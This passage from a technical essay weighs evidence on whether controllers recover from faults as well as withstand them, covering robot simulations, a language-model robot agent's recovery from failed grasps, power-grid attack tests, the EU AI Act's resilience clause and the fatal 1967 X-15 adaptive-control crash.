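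Jayasinghe and colleagues also tested a delayed fault outside the training range. The controller trained with random faults and the one that estimates the fault both collapsed, while the residual controller regained a substantial part of its performance. Supporters of resilience would hope for this result, but it depended on the old way of moving still being useful after the fault, because the residual controller always steers towards a recording of the healthy robot. A robot that has lost a leg needs a different gait, and copying the old one more faithfully could make it fall sooner.

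When the researchers weakened all of Humanoid's joints at once, it collapsed almost immediately with or without correction, so they restricted the motor and damping faults to the hips, knees and ankles. At the highest severities, the corrected controller sometimes did worse than the frozen one. All these experiments took place in simulation, and total reward doesn't distinguish a quick recovery from a small drop in performance.

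If a fault persists, the residual controller keeps using part of its limited range to cancel it. Jayasinghe and colleagues therefore record the corrections once they have settled and fit a fixed linear rule that reproduces them. This frees that part of the controller's range for the next fault. They had to fit a separate rule for each fault and severity because fitting one rule to several was unstable.

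### How fast the robots recovered

*Residual Control for Fast Recovery* measures recovery time. Jayasinghe and colleagues simulated a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, for 5,000 steps. At step 500 they weakened its motors, increased its mass or changed the friction, and left the change in place. They tested each change at six severities, with 30 trials per severity. Recovery time is the number of steps until the smoothed reward regains half of what it lost.

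They compared their controller with ten others. The table shows one severity of each change. A value of 4,500 means the robot didn't reach half-recovery before the run ended.

| Controller | Motors at 76% strength | Mass 15% higher | Friction 2.1 times normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, healthy training only | 4,500 | 1,950 | 4,500 |
| Bounded residual | 3,962 | 168 | 173 |
| **Other online methods** | | | |
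| Model-reference adaptive control | 2,442 | 2,929 | 4,361 |
| Recursive least squares | 2,230 | 2,553 | 4,102 |
| Continued reinforcement learning | 3,802 | 3,813 | 4,356 |
| **Trained on varied conditions** | | | |
| Domain randomisation | 3,778 | 3,334 | 3,727 |
| Adversarial training | 2,260 | 2,867 | 2,711 |
| PEARL (infers conditions from experience) | 3,512 | 2,886 | 4,500 |
| Residual trained beforehand | 3,590 | 1,834 | 2,290 |
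| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 4,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Online system identification | 4,500 | 3,556 | 4,500 |

Model-reference adaptive control adjusts its parameters to make the plant follow a model of the desired behaviour, and recursive least squares fits parameters to all the data so far. Both are classical methods, decades older than the other methods in the table.

With extra mass or friction, the bounded residual controller regained half of the lost reward more than ten times as fast as any rival. But the loss was small, since even the frozen controller's reward in the last part of the run was 100% of normal with the extra mass and 93% with the extra friction.

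Weakened motors left the frozen controller with 43% of its normal reward. The residual controller cut the recovery time by only 12%, and seven of the ten other controllers reached half-recovery sooner. Jayasinghe and colleagues write that their method "consistently achieves the fastest recovery", but their own table contradicts this.

Their recovery times make some of those seven look better than they were. Recovery time is measured to the moment the reward first regains half its loss, even if it falls again, and a deeper drop lowers that halfway mark. The robot with model-reference adaptive control finished at 39% of its normal reward, and its total reward over the run was lower than with no adaptation. Recursive least squares finished at 46%, and the bounded residual at 67%. De Lara's stricter definition requires a system to become acceptable and stay so, and neither classical method met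 it in any useful sense.

This doesn't account for the results of PEARL, which had trained on varied conditions. PEARL reached half-recovery sooner than the bounded residual, finished at 91% of its normal reward and earned a total reward of 18,260, compared with the residual's 13,520. The residual trained beforehand also did slightly better on every measure than the one learned during the run. If motors are expected to weaken, this evidence favors training for it beforehand.

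Jayasinghe and colleagues repeated the tests on other robots. Cassie, a two-legged robot, took 1,351 steps to reach half-recovery from extra mass with the frozen controller and 601 with the correction. After an increase in friction, it took 2,800 and 142 steps. The H1 humanoid took 298 and 116 steps for mass, and 465 and 373 for friction. The Scout, a wheeled vehicle, recovered about 20% faster on average with the correction. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a physical Scout, which was a useful but easy check on the simulations. A wheeled vehicle on level ground has little risk of falling over, so the demonstration is limited evidence of whether a walking robot could learn its correction before it falls.

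### Does online correction matter more than earlier exposure?

Jayasinghe and colleagues credit their results to the separate, bounded correction, which required no exposure to disturbances during training. If they are right, recovery speed depends more on how a controller applies corrections while it runs than on whether it has been exposed to similar changes before. This would strengthen the case for resilience, because engineers can't expose a controller to events they haven't thought of.

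The mass and friction results on the Go1 support the claim, as does a test that removed parts of the method. Without the gate that weakens opposing corrections, recovery from extra mass took 3,367 steps instead of 168, which is worse than the frozen controller's 1,950. Without the filter that picks out recent changes, recovery took 1,127 steps. Removing the split between fast and slow learning increased it only to 186. The details of how a correction enters the loop make a large difference to this method.

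The results for weakened motors and for Cassie suggest that exposure during training matters at least as much as online correction. A frozen Cassie controller that had trained with domain randomisation, and had no online correction, recovered about as fast as the residual controller. It took 594 steps to recover from extra mass, against 601 for the residual controller, and 151 steps after the friction increase, against 142.

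The comparison is also muddled because the controllers have different networks, training methods and levels of normal performance. A fair test would involve training two versions of the same network for the same number of training steps, one on a healthy robot and one on varied robots, then running each with and without the bounded correction. Suppose the healthy-trained network takes 2,000 steps to recover alone and 1,500 with the correction, while the network trained on varied robots takes 400 alone and 350 with it. Exposure alone would save 1,600 steps and correction alone would save 500, so the claim would be false for that robot and fault.

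To refute the claim more generally, exposure would have to save more steps on several robots and for faults severe enough to cause a large loss. The test should also include faults outside the training range. If exposure still saved more steps on those faults, the claim would fail for unforeseen events, where supporters of resilience need it to hold. If exposure saved more steps only inside the range, they could reasonably keep the claim for unforeseen events and give it up for listed ones.

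### General-purpose agents that control robots

Large AI models trained mainly on text and images can now control robot arms directly, taking camera images as input and producing numerical commands as output. They have no adaptive law, but when a grasp misses, the next image shows the object still on the table, and the model can try something else.

In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) studied how often this works. They collected runs in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra handled objects in 12 sets of tasks, such as stacking blocks and plugging in connectors. The model stated the aim of each action as it acted, for example "close around the purple block". A second copy of GPT-6 Astra then compared this aim with the pictures, decided whether the action had failed and named the kind of failure.

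The analysis covers 12,163 failed actions. The agent recovered from 38.9% of them within ten further actions and from 57.7% by the end of the episode. A failure counted as recovered if a later action visibly repaired it or worked around it. After a missed grasp, a new grasp counted only once the object rose with the gripper. Lifting an empty gripper didn't count, even if the agent had said it would lift it. In one case, the agent failed to grasp a ball inside a cup and picked up the cup instead. This counted as a recovery because the agent could then pour the ball out.

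Two counting rules affect the total. If the agent misses the same block twice and then picks it up, both misses count as recovered, and a recovery counts even if the episode later fails for another reason. When Du and colleagues counted only the first failure in each episode, the recovery rate was 76.2%, so later failures were evidently harder to repair. Most of the data (9,923 failures) come from RoboDojo, one of 12 sets of tasks. If all the sets have equal weight, the recovery rate is 63.7%.

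Recovery depended heavily on the kind of failure. The agent recovered from 63.7% of failed grasps but only 35.7% of alignment failures, such as a plug held beside its socket. More attempts at alignment hardly helped after the first 30 actions. In 9.5% of the grasp failures, the gripper was already empty when the agent gave the command. The agent carried on as though it still held the object, and it couldn't correct a failure it hadn't detected.

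Across the 12 sets of tasks, the recovery rate correlated at 0.81 with the success rate of episodes that contained a failure. Of all successful episodes, 49.8% contained at least one failed action. Episodes without a failure succeeded 75.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% for those with one or two failures and 13.3% for those with three or more.

Some of this correlation is almost automatic, because an agent usually can't finish a task with a necessary step undone. Easy tasks also raise both the recovery rate and the success rate. But an agent can have a decent recovery rate and a poor success rate. In RoboDojo, the agent recovered from 57% of its failures but succeeded in only 17% of the episodes that contained a failure. Those episodes averaged six failures, and one unrepaired failure can ruin a task. If each failure had an independent 57% chance of repair, the agent would repair all six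 in about 3% of episodes.

The checks on the judging are fairly reassuring, although using the same model as controller and judge is a reason for suspicion. Human annotators labelled 264 actions in a test sample as failures, and GPT-6 Astra judged only 19 of them successful, fewer than any other model tested. The check on the recoveries themselves was small, with a second reading of 24 failures matching the first in 21 cases.

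These failures were also mostly the agent's own mistakes with a working robot. Du and colleagues didn't weaken a motor or remove a finger, so the 57.7% is not comparable with the recovery of a damaged robot. The agent was also slow, taking a median of 31.9 seconds to decide on an action on a set of 74 tasks, compared with 0.11 seconds for a specialised robot controller. That delay is acceptable when a robot is moving a block on a table, but too long when the robot is falling. If a faster controller first brought a faulty robot to a safe stop, such an agent might still be useful for choosing a task that the robot can still do.

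## Does withstanding a disturbance go with recovering from one?

The recovery methods described so far all add something to a controller, such as a map of gaits, an adaptive law or a bounded correction. A designer could avoid this work if controllers that withstand disturbances well also tend to recover well from the ones that overwhelm them, because training for robustness would then improve resilience too. Otherwise, she has to build and measure resilience separately.

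### Two scores for the same policy

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested on a large scale whether withstanding a disturbance goes with recovering from one, in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several controllers learn together and share one reward. For example, two drones may each have a policy, and neither receives much reward unless both reach their goals.

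Each policy gets two scores. Robustness is the expected return while a perturbation continues:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi, u} \Big[ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \Big]$$

Here $u$ is a perturbation from the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, $s_0$ is a normal starting state, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Resilience is the expected return from a state $s_u$ that the perturbation has produced by step $t_u$, with the perturbation now gone:

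$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s_u \sim \rho_u} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi} \Big[ \sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \Big]$$

To score a walking robot's robustness, the experimenter would have it walk in constant wind. To score its resilience, the experimenter would start it in the position the wind had left it in, perhaps on its side, and let it continue without wind.

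This resilience score covers only part of what supporters of resilience want. The perturbation is temporary, so the score doesn't measure recovery from permanent damage, such as a lost leg. The policies are also fixed, so they recover through ordinary feedback rather than online adaptation.

The robustness and resilience scores aren't fully independent. Li and colleagues start the resilience test from the state that a policy reached under the perturbation. A policy that withstood the perturbation well usually starts closer to normal and has less to recover from, which makes robust policies look resilient.

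### What 82,620 experiments found

Li and colleagues used 18 simulated tasks in four environments: pairs of robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and voltage control on power grids. They applied 13 types of perturbation. Six corrupt what the controllers observe, using random noise, noise chosen to change the next action as much as possible, or noise from a trained adversary. Each kind of noise affects either all the controllers mildly or one of them strongly. Another six corrupt the actions in a similar way. The last type changes the environment, for example by adding obstacles or raising the demand for power.

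They also varied 15 hyperparameters, which are settings an engineer chooses before training, such as network size. Changing one at a time gave 34 variants. With 18 tasks and five random seeds, that makes 3,060 combinations, and each received one score for normal conditions, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience. They count each score as an "experiment", for a total of 82,620.

Under mild perturbations, policies that did well in normal conditions also tended to be robust and resilient. This link weakened as the perturbations did more damage, with a correlation between weakening and damage of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. Li and colleagues also report that robustness and resilience correlated only weakly with each other under strong perturbations, and they conclude that the two properties behave independently there.

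That conclusion may be too strong. If a perturbation makes nearly every policy fail, the remaining differences between scores are mostly due to chance, and the correlation will be weak even if the two properties are related. But the advice to measure both is sound, since a good score in normal conditions is a poor predictor of performance under severe perturbations.

*ControlHarbor* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents design controllers for simulated walking machines, gives similar evidence about robustness. On a two-legged walker, a controller that matched the reward of a learned policy survived none of four perturbations, while a design with 69% of that reward survived all four. But on a humanoid, one design matched the learned policy's reward and stayed upright and moving in over 94% of runs under every perturbation. A controller can therefore be robust and perform well in normal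 conditions, but designing only for normal performance may not make it robust.

### When the two properties separate

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the learned policies are resilient but not robust. Two drones each fly to their own goal while an adversary slightly distorts their observations. They get close but drift around their goals because the distortion keeps misleading them. When the distortion stops, they fly accurately to their goals from wherever they are.

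In another example, two drones share a goal among obstacles. They still reach it when the experimenters add more and larger obstacles, apart from minor collisions. But when they start from a perturbed state near the goal, without the extra obstacles, one of them accelerates too hard and overshoots, and then both struggle to settle. These policies are robust but not resilient. (The paper's appendix attaches the two labels the wrong way round.)

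Li and colleagues attribute the second failure to the drones' having had little practice at starting so close to the goal, since they normally began farther away. A lack of resilience can therefore be a gap in training. A designer who knows about the gap can close it without online adaptation, in this case by starting some training runs near the goal.

The results also give a reason to test with more than one kind of perturbation. Policies that coped well with corrupted observations didn't reliably cope with corrupted actions or a changed environment. Similarly, policies that coped well with a mild perturbation of every controller didn't reliably cope with a strong perturbation of one. Li and colleagues call these abilities "uncorrelated", but their statistical tests show only that correlations were lower between kinds of perturbation than within each kind.

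### Gains from tuning alone

For each task, Li and colleagues then looked for the hyperparameters with the best combined score. On average, these raised normal performance by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34% compared with the default settings. These gains came without training the policies against perturbations or giving them a recovery mechanism, which is a reason to try ordinary tuning before more elaborate methods.

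The gain in resilience was closer to the gain in normal performance than to the gain in robustness, which makes sense because the resilience test is an ordinary run from an unusual start. Exploring more varied actions during training also improved all three scores for two of the three learning algorithms. Li and colleagues think it helped resilience by taking the policies through more states.

The exact percentages are less reliable, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same kinds of scores that they then reported, and the best of many variants usually looks better than it is. Early stopping, one of their recommendations, has the same problem. It saves the version of a policy with the highest sum of normal performance, robustness and resilience, so the engineer needs to have the perturbations available during training. Early stopping alone raised robustness by 13.62% and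 resilience by 2.48%.

In a further, more convincing test, Li and colleagues took the settings they had chosen for ordinary methods and used them with ERNIE, which trains policies to resist perturbations. Robustness rose by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%. But the tasks and types of perturbation were the same as before, so the result supports using the settings with a new learning method but doesn't show that they can be relied on for a new kind of event.

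### How far a fixed policy can recover

A fixed policy can sometimes recover from much larger disturbances than those it was trained on. In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition*, Mandralis, Murray and Gharib (2025) trained one for a 5.5-kilogram drone that folds in mid-air and lands on its wheels. As the drone folds, its propellers tilt away from vertical until even full thrust can't hold it up, so it has little thrust to spare for correcting a push.

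In training, random pushes reached 0.2 times the maximum thrust of one propeller. Mandralis and colleagues then tested 64 pushes in simulation, varying their direction and raising their force from 0.6 to 8 times that thrust. The policy landed gently and close to its target after pushes of up to 5 or 6 times that thrust, at least 25 times the largest force in training. They don't state how long the test pushes lasted, so the difference in total impulse could be larger or smaller. After stronger pushes, the policy landed too hard or too far away.

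They compared the learned policy with model predictive control, which repeatedly uses a model of the drone to plan the next two seconds. This controller sometimes recovered from pushes that the learned policy could not, so the drone's physical limits don't fully explain the learned policy's failures. But under model predictive control the drone often hit the ground too fast, even after smaller pushes.

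The researchers also changed the thrust of the four propellers to 80%, 90%, 85% and 110% of normal. The learned policy still recovered from considerable pushes, though from a much smaller range of them, while the predictive controller failed almost every test. In the policy's training, the thrust of all four propellers had varied together by up to 20% in either direction, but never unevenly, so the individual values were familiar and only the combination was new. This was a milder test than losing a propeller. The predictive controller also could not estimate the fault, and Mandralis and colleagues say that being able to do so would probably have helped it considerably.

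Both controllers landed the physical drone successfully, but Mandralis and colleagues have not yet repeated the push and fault tests on it. In simulation, at least, ordinary feedback allowed substantial recovery without online adaptation.

Whether a pushed drone shows robustness or resilience depends on the threshold for acceptable performance. If the drone must stay within half a metre of its planned path, it fails and then recovers, which is resilience, but if it only has to land gently near the target, it never fails, which is robustness. The same feedback can therefore provide both properties when pushes are brief. A controller is more likely to have one without the other when a fault lasts or when the disturbance puts it in a state its policy has little experience of.

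### Measuring recovery on a power grid

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) finds that simulated household robots with similar success and safety scores can differ considerably in how they recover, which is a good reason to measure recovery directly. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, propose a set of measures for power grids. They tested one learned agent that recommends actions, such as changing how the lines connect, to a human operator when lines carry too much power. They ran 35 tests on a 14-node grid in the open-source simulator Grid2Op, each lasting up to 8,064 five-minute steps (28 days).

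Three "perturbation agents" altered the measurements that the learned agent received:

- The random agent imitates faulty equipment. At each step it may corrupt one reading, setting it to zero or multiplying it by a random factor, for half an hour on average.
- The gradient agent changes readings by up to 10% at every step to make the learned agent's best action look worse.
- The learned attacker uses reinforcement learning to choose when to attack and how. It can replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, or change readings by up to 10% to provoke a particular action.

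To measure robustness, Tjhay and colleagues compare total reward and the time until the grid fails with and without the perturbations, and count how often the agent changes its action. To measure resilience, they time how long a dip in reward takes to reach its lowest point (degradation) and how long reward then takes to reach its highest later point (restoration). They also measure the area between the normal and perturbed reward curves. They apply similar measures to the state of the grid, comparing it with the state it would have had without false readings.

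The agent kept over 90% of its normal reward and survival time against the gradient agent and against all but the highest setting of the random agent. It kept less than 30% of either against the learned attacker. The resilience results are harder to interpret. The table gives averages, and its percentages are the random agent's chance of adding a new false reading at each step.

| Perturbation agent | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Steps to restore reward | Area per 1,000 steps | Steps to restore grid state |
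|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 6.1 | 527 | 47 | 331 |
| Random, 40% | 14.8 | 481 | 146 | 339 |
| Random, 60% | 19.3 | 411 | 55 | 321 |
| Random, 80% | 26.6 | 393 | 111 | 288 |
| Random, 100% | 33.7 | 405 | 78 | 304 |
| Gradient | 1.7 | 467 | 10 | 452 |
| Learned attacker | 53.4 | 518 | 109 | 1,057 |

The learned attacker cut the grid's survival time by more than 70%, but reward recovered slightly faster from it than from the mildest random agent. One likely reason is that a blackout ends the run, so dips that the controller never recovered from don't lengthen the average. Reward also recovered faster as random errors became more frequent, and the area rose and fell without a clear pattern. The grid's state is a better guide here, since it took about three times as long to recover from the learned attacker as from random errors.

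The formula also treats the highest point after a dip as restoration, even if performance never becomes acceptable again. This can make a good recovery look slow. If reward returns to normal after 20 steps but peaks slightly higher after 500, the restoration time is 500. A threshold for acceptable performance, chosen beforehand, would solve both problems. Tjhay and colleagues plan to develop such thresholds with grid operators.

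The perturbation agents change the learned agent's inputs but not the grid itself. The agent therefore recovers from mistakes it makes after false readings, and the experiment doesn't test whether it could cope with a storm that brings down lines. This kind of recovery also differs from the kind Li and colleagues measure, because the false readings may continue throughout it. A controller could score well on one kind of resilience and badly on the other.

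### A controller under cyberattack

Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026) also studied false readings, in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*. They simulated a simple plant with one input and one output, and attacked its measurements by adding a growing bias, adding noise or freezing them at the last value. A learned policy adjusted the settings of a conventional controller while it ran. The controller was either predictive or PID, the standard industrial type, which reacts to the present error, its running total and its rate of change.

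Garcés and colleagues compared four reward functions for training the policy. Two of them were

$$r_k = \kappa\,(e_{k-1}^2 - e_k^2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_k = \kappa\,(V_{k-1} - V_k), \quad V_k = e_k^2 + \lambda I_k^2$$

where $e_k$ is the error at step $k$, $I_k$ is its running total, and $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants. The "progressive" reward on the left led to fast learning but weaker resilience. The "Lyapunov" reward on the right gave the best resilience.

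One possible reason is that the progressive reward, summed over time, depends only on the first and last errors if we ignore discounting and the separate penalties for control effort. A controller whose error starts at 3 and ends at 1 earns $8\kappa$, even if the error rises to 10 in between. With the Lyapunov reward, a long error in one direction also builds up a large running total, which lowers the reward unless later errors cancel it.

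No controller came first on resilience, tracking error and computing cost together. The most resilient was a predictive controller trained with the Lyapunov reward, while a PID controller trained with the progressive reward learned faster and had a low error but coped less well with attacks. This is evidence against assuming that an accurate controller will also be a resilient one, but it depends on how Garcés and colleagues measure resilience. One of their measures, adaptive capacity, is

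$$\text{AdC} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error after recovery}}{\text{mean squared error before the attack}}$$

with negative values raised to 0. If the error is 4 before the attack and returns to 4 afterwards, the controller has recovered fully but scores 0. It also scores 0 if the error rises to 400 and stays there. It scores 0.75 only if the error falls to 1, so the formula rewards ending up better than before, and even a perfect return to normal earns nothing. Garcés and colleagues describe middling scores as partial recovery, which doesn't match their formula. Their other main measure of resilience, the distance left before the plant reaches its operating limits, is more sensible, but it describes safety margins more than recovery.

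### What the EU's AI Act requires

These problems matter to regulators, who need measures that separate a recovered system from a failed one. Tjhay and colleagues write that the European Union's AI Act stresses robustness but provides no method for measuring it or for addressing resilience. They are right about the missing method, but the Act does mention resilience. Article 15, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies".

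That phrase could mean withstanding faults or recovering from them, and "as possible" sets no threshold. The article doesn't specify how to measure resilience, but requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods. A manufacturer could therefore test only how well a controller withstands faults and claim to have covered resilience too. The multi-agent results suggest that this would be a mistake.

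There is still time to develop better measures before the duties in the European Union's *Article 15* start. According to the timetable published with it, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as running electricity supplies, and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery.

### The scripted surprise

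Even with a good measure of recovery, an experiment can only test recovery from events that somebody thought of. *Adaptive Utility driven Resource Orchestration for Resilient AI (AURORA-AI)*, by Mhapsekar, Cherkaoui and colleagues (2026), illustrates how little a single scripted event can prove. Its controller divides a computing budget among five AI models and has no physical plant, but tests of robots can have the same weakness.

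At step 160 of the 350-step simulation, a scripted "black swan" cuts overall performance from about 0.92 to below 0.55. Mhapsekar and colleagues report that AURORA-AI recovered in 0 steps, a controller trained by reinforcement learning in 22, and one that always divides the budget equally in 88.

The zero comes from counting recovery as soon as performance returns to within 2% of its earlier level. According to the paper, performance bounced back, dipped again to near 0.77 and then climbed to normal. The second dip was about 17% below normal, so by De Lara's definition the system had not yet recovered when performance first bounced back. An internal measure of instability took about 20 steps to settle.

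The event also suited the controller. AURORA-AI responded by moving most of the budget to the most stable of the five models. If the event had damaged all five equally, the controller would have had no better place to move the budget. Mhapsekar and colleagues say they designed the simulation to exercise each part of their theory. That is a reasonable way to check that a method works as intended, but an event designed for that purpose is planned, whereas a black swan is unforeseen.

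A single success is weak evidence even about the scripted event. If the event varied from run to run, a controller that recovered from only 5% of its versions would still pass a single test one time in twenty. To be 95% confident of a recovery rate of at least 90%, the experimenters would need 29 successes in a row. This calculation also assumes that they draw the test events at random from those the controller will meet in use, which they can't do for unforeseen events because nobody has listed them.

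### Keeping the test secret from the designers

Experimenters can, however, test with events that the designers didn't prepare for. The simplest way is to hold out some kinds of fault during training and tuning, then use them once in a final test. The held-out faults should differ in kind from the training faults. A controller trained with a weak left motor will probably cope with a weak right one, but that is little evidence that it would cope with a broken sensor.

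Li and colleagues found that performance under one kind of corrupted observation predicts performance under another fairly well, so holding out only one of the 13 perturbations would often be too easy a test. A harder test would be to choose the hyperparameters using corrupted observations and actions, then measure the gains in changed environments. If most of the 34.78% and 60.34% gains remained, the case for tuning would be much stronger.

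Designers who choose the held-out faults themselves, as Cully and colleagues did when they tested their robot with missing legs, still know which faults the controller will face. A held-out set also loses its value with use, because designers who see a poor result will improve the controller until it passes.

Outsiders can provide a stricter test. The designers freeze the controller and hand over a sealed list of every fault they considered. A second team, which has access to the robot but not the list, then chooses its own faults. Any faults not on the list test the controller on events its designers overlooked.

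The overlap between the two teams' lists also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both teams missed. Suppose the designers listed 40 faults and the outsiders 30, with 20 in common. The outsiders thought of half the designers' faults. If they were equally likely to think of any fault, their 30 are about half of all the faults, so there are about 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 different faults, which leaves about 10 that neither team listed. The true number missed is probably higher, because some faults are harder for both teams to think of.

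Outsiders may also choose a fault that no controller could survive, such as removing all six legs. Failing that test doesn't count against the controller. It is fairer to compare the controller with one designed for that fault. If an engineer who has seen the damage can make the robot walk at 0.25 metres per second, and the robot reaches 0.20 by itself, it has achieved 80% of the practical speed.

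### Using real incidents

Field accidents are the only test events that nobody had to imagine. Engineers can sort them by date, build a controller using only those before a certain year, and test it on the later ones. For instance, they could use the runaway thrusters on the Nauka module in July 2021 to test a spacecraft controller built only from earlier records. The designers must also avoid using what they have since learned about the accident, which is harder to enforce than a cut-off date for data.

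Replaying an incident with a new controller requires a simulator, because the log records what happened under the old controller and the new one would have given different commands. Someone has to add the fault to the simulator, which may be hard if the accident destroyed the robot and its sensors. Incident records can also make recovery look rarer than it is, because a robot that stumbles and recovers may never generate a report.

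A fleet allows a more direct comparison. The warehouse owner could install a recovery method on 100 of her 200 robots, chosen at random, and leave the rest unchanged. If each robot breaks down twice a year, each group will have about 200 breakdowns in a year, including some whose causes nobody predicted. She can then compare the groups' time out of service and the number of robots destroyed, without scripting any of the events.

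This would be good evidence about the surprises that warehouse robots commonly meet, but much weaker evidence about an event that happens once in 20 years, because most one-year trials would not include it. Like gradual rollouts, the method works best when the machines are expendable.

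## Does repair undo what already worked?

Test results apply only to the version of a controller that engineers tested, so its owner can no longer rely on them once the controller changes itself in operation. A change that helps with one fault may also spoil behaviour that worked before. Supporters of robustness see this as the main reason to leave a tested controller alone.

The objection is weaker after serious damage. Tests on a six-legged robot don't show how its frozen controller will behave with five legs, so leaving the controller unchanged also means running an untested system. The objection is strongest when the controller wrongly detects a fault and changes even though the plant is healthy.

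### A flight controller that adjusted itself

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew both in dense air and at altitudes with almost no air, so the same movement of a tail surface could turn it sharply or do almost nothing. A controller's gain is the number by which it multiplies an error to get a command. Two of the three X-15s had feedback systems with a fixed gain. The third, X-15-3, had a Honeywell system called the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain.

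NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a system that raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. This kept the gain near the highest usable value without measuring the air.

The leaning robot shows why that value changes. Suppose the command is $u = -gx$, where $g$ is the gain. Ignoring the limit on commands, the next lean is $(1.2 - bg)\,x$, so the lean shrinks only if $bg$ is between 0.2 and 2.2. If the actuator strength $b$ is 0.1, like a tail surface in thin air, any gain between 2 and 22 works. If $b$ is 1, the gain must be between 0.2 and 2.2. A gain of 20 therefore works at first, but if the controller keeps it as the actuator gets stronger, the robot overcorrects violently.

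The MH-96 flew 65 times. NASA found that it made the aircraft respond almost identically in nearly all aerodynamic conditions, without the designers needing accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The system still worked when engineers coated one side of the tail with about a centimetre of heat-shield material. On re-entry, it damped oscillations earlier than the fixed-gain system did, and NASA considered it superior for flights out of the atmosphere.

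The system also sometimes cut its gain when the pilot needed it, because pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise could resemble an oscillation. On one flight, noise made control so poor that the pilot switched to working the small steering rockets by hand. Large commands could instead overload the electronics and hide a real oscillation, and the gain then rose past the safe limit. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

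### The crash of November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew X-15-3 on its last flight, on 15 November 1967. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc one minute after release, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted slowly to the right. It reached its peak altitude of about 80 kilometres, and 70 seconds later Adams reported a spin.

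The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30, upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began to swing the control surfaces between their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

The official accident board concluded that Adams had lost control through distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, and that the electrical disturbance had added to his workload. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the aircraft's design and on ground control, which kept reassuring Adams despite clear signs of malfunction. They think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting the mission. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also connects the pilot's decisions to failures in the electrical, control and instrument systems.

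The adaptive system didn't start this accident, but it probably made it unsurvivable. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to loads from the oscillating control surfaces and note that the system was already known to oscillate near maximum gain. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he switched to manual control, but the evidence indicates that he forgot. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation, although he would still have had to pull out of the dive.

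*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. A single accident can't show that adaptive control was more dangerous than fixed gains. X-15-3 made 65 of the programme's 199 flights, so if every flight had been equally risky, the chance that the fatal one would be on X-15-3 was about one in three. The stronger evidence against the MH-96 is the mechanism, which had caused trouble on earlier flights.

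### Would a modern adaptive controller have saved the aircraft?

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the accident with a model of the aircraft and a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path near the peak and entered a spinning dive, and the controller's gains began to oscillate. Unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one never came out of the spin.

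Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which adjusts many parameters and has a mathematical proof of stability. The new controller recovered from the same fault and completed the flight. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller.

That claim is much too strong. They worked from a transcript of radio messages because they had no recorded data from the flight, and they chose a fault that reproduced most of the events. In the timeline by Barshi and colleagues, the electrical disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin, whereas the simulated loss of control effectiveness is permanent. The new controller's equations also include a term for that loss, so the test used the kind of fault the controller was built to handle. The simulation is good evidence that adaptive control has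 improved since the 1960s, but weak evidence about what would have happened to Adams. A later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more careful and describes its analysis as "how and what if" scenarios.

### Adaptive control on a deliberately damaged F-15

NASA kept working on adaptive flight control after the X-15. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive system planned for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15's. In the 2000s, NASA also flew a modified F-15 fighter whose Intelligent Flight Control System used a neural network to change the flight controls in response to errors, without first identifying their cause.

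Engineers simulated two kinds of damage in flight. In one test, they changed the feedback to the canards, the small wings near the nose, to make the aircraft less stable. In the other, they froze one of the two stabilators, the movable tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. A pitch command then moved only one side of the tail, so it produced only half the expected pitching force and also rolled the aircraft.

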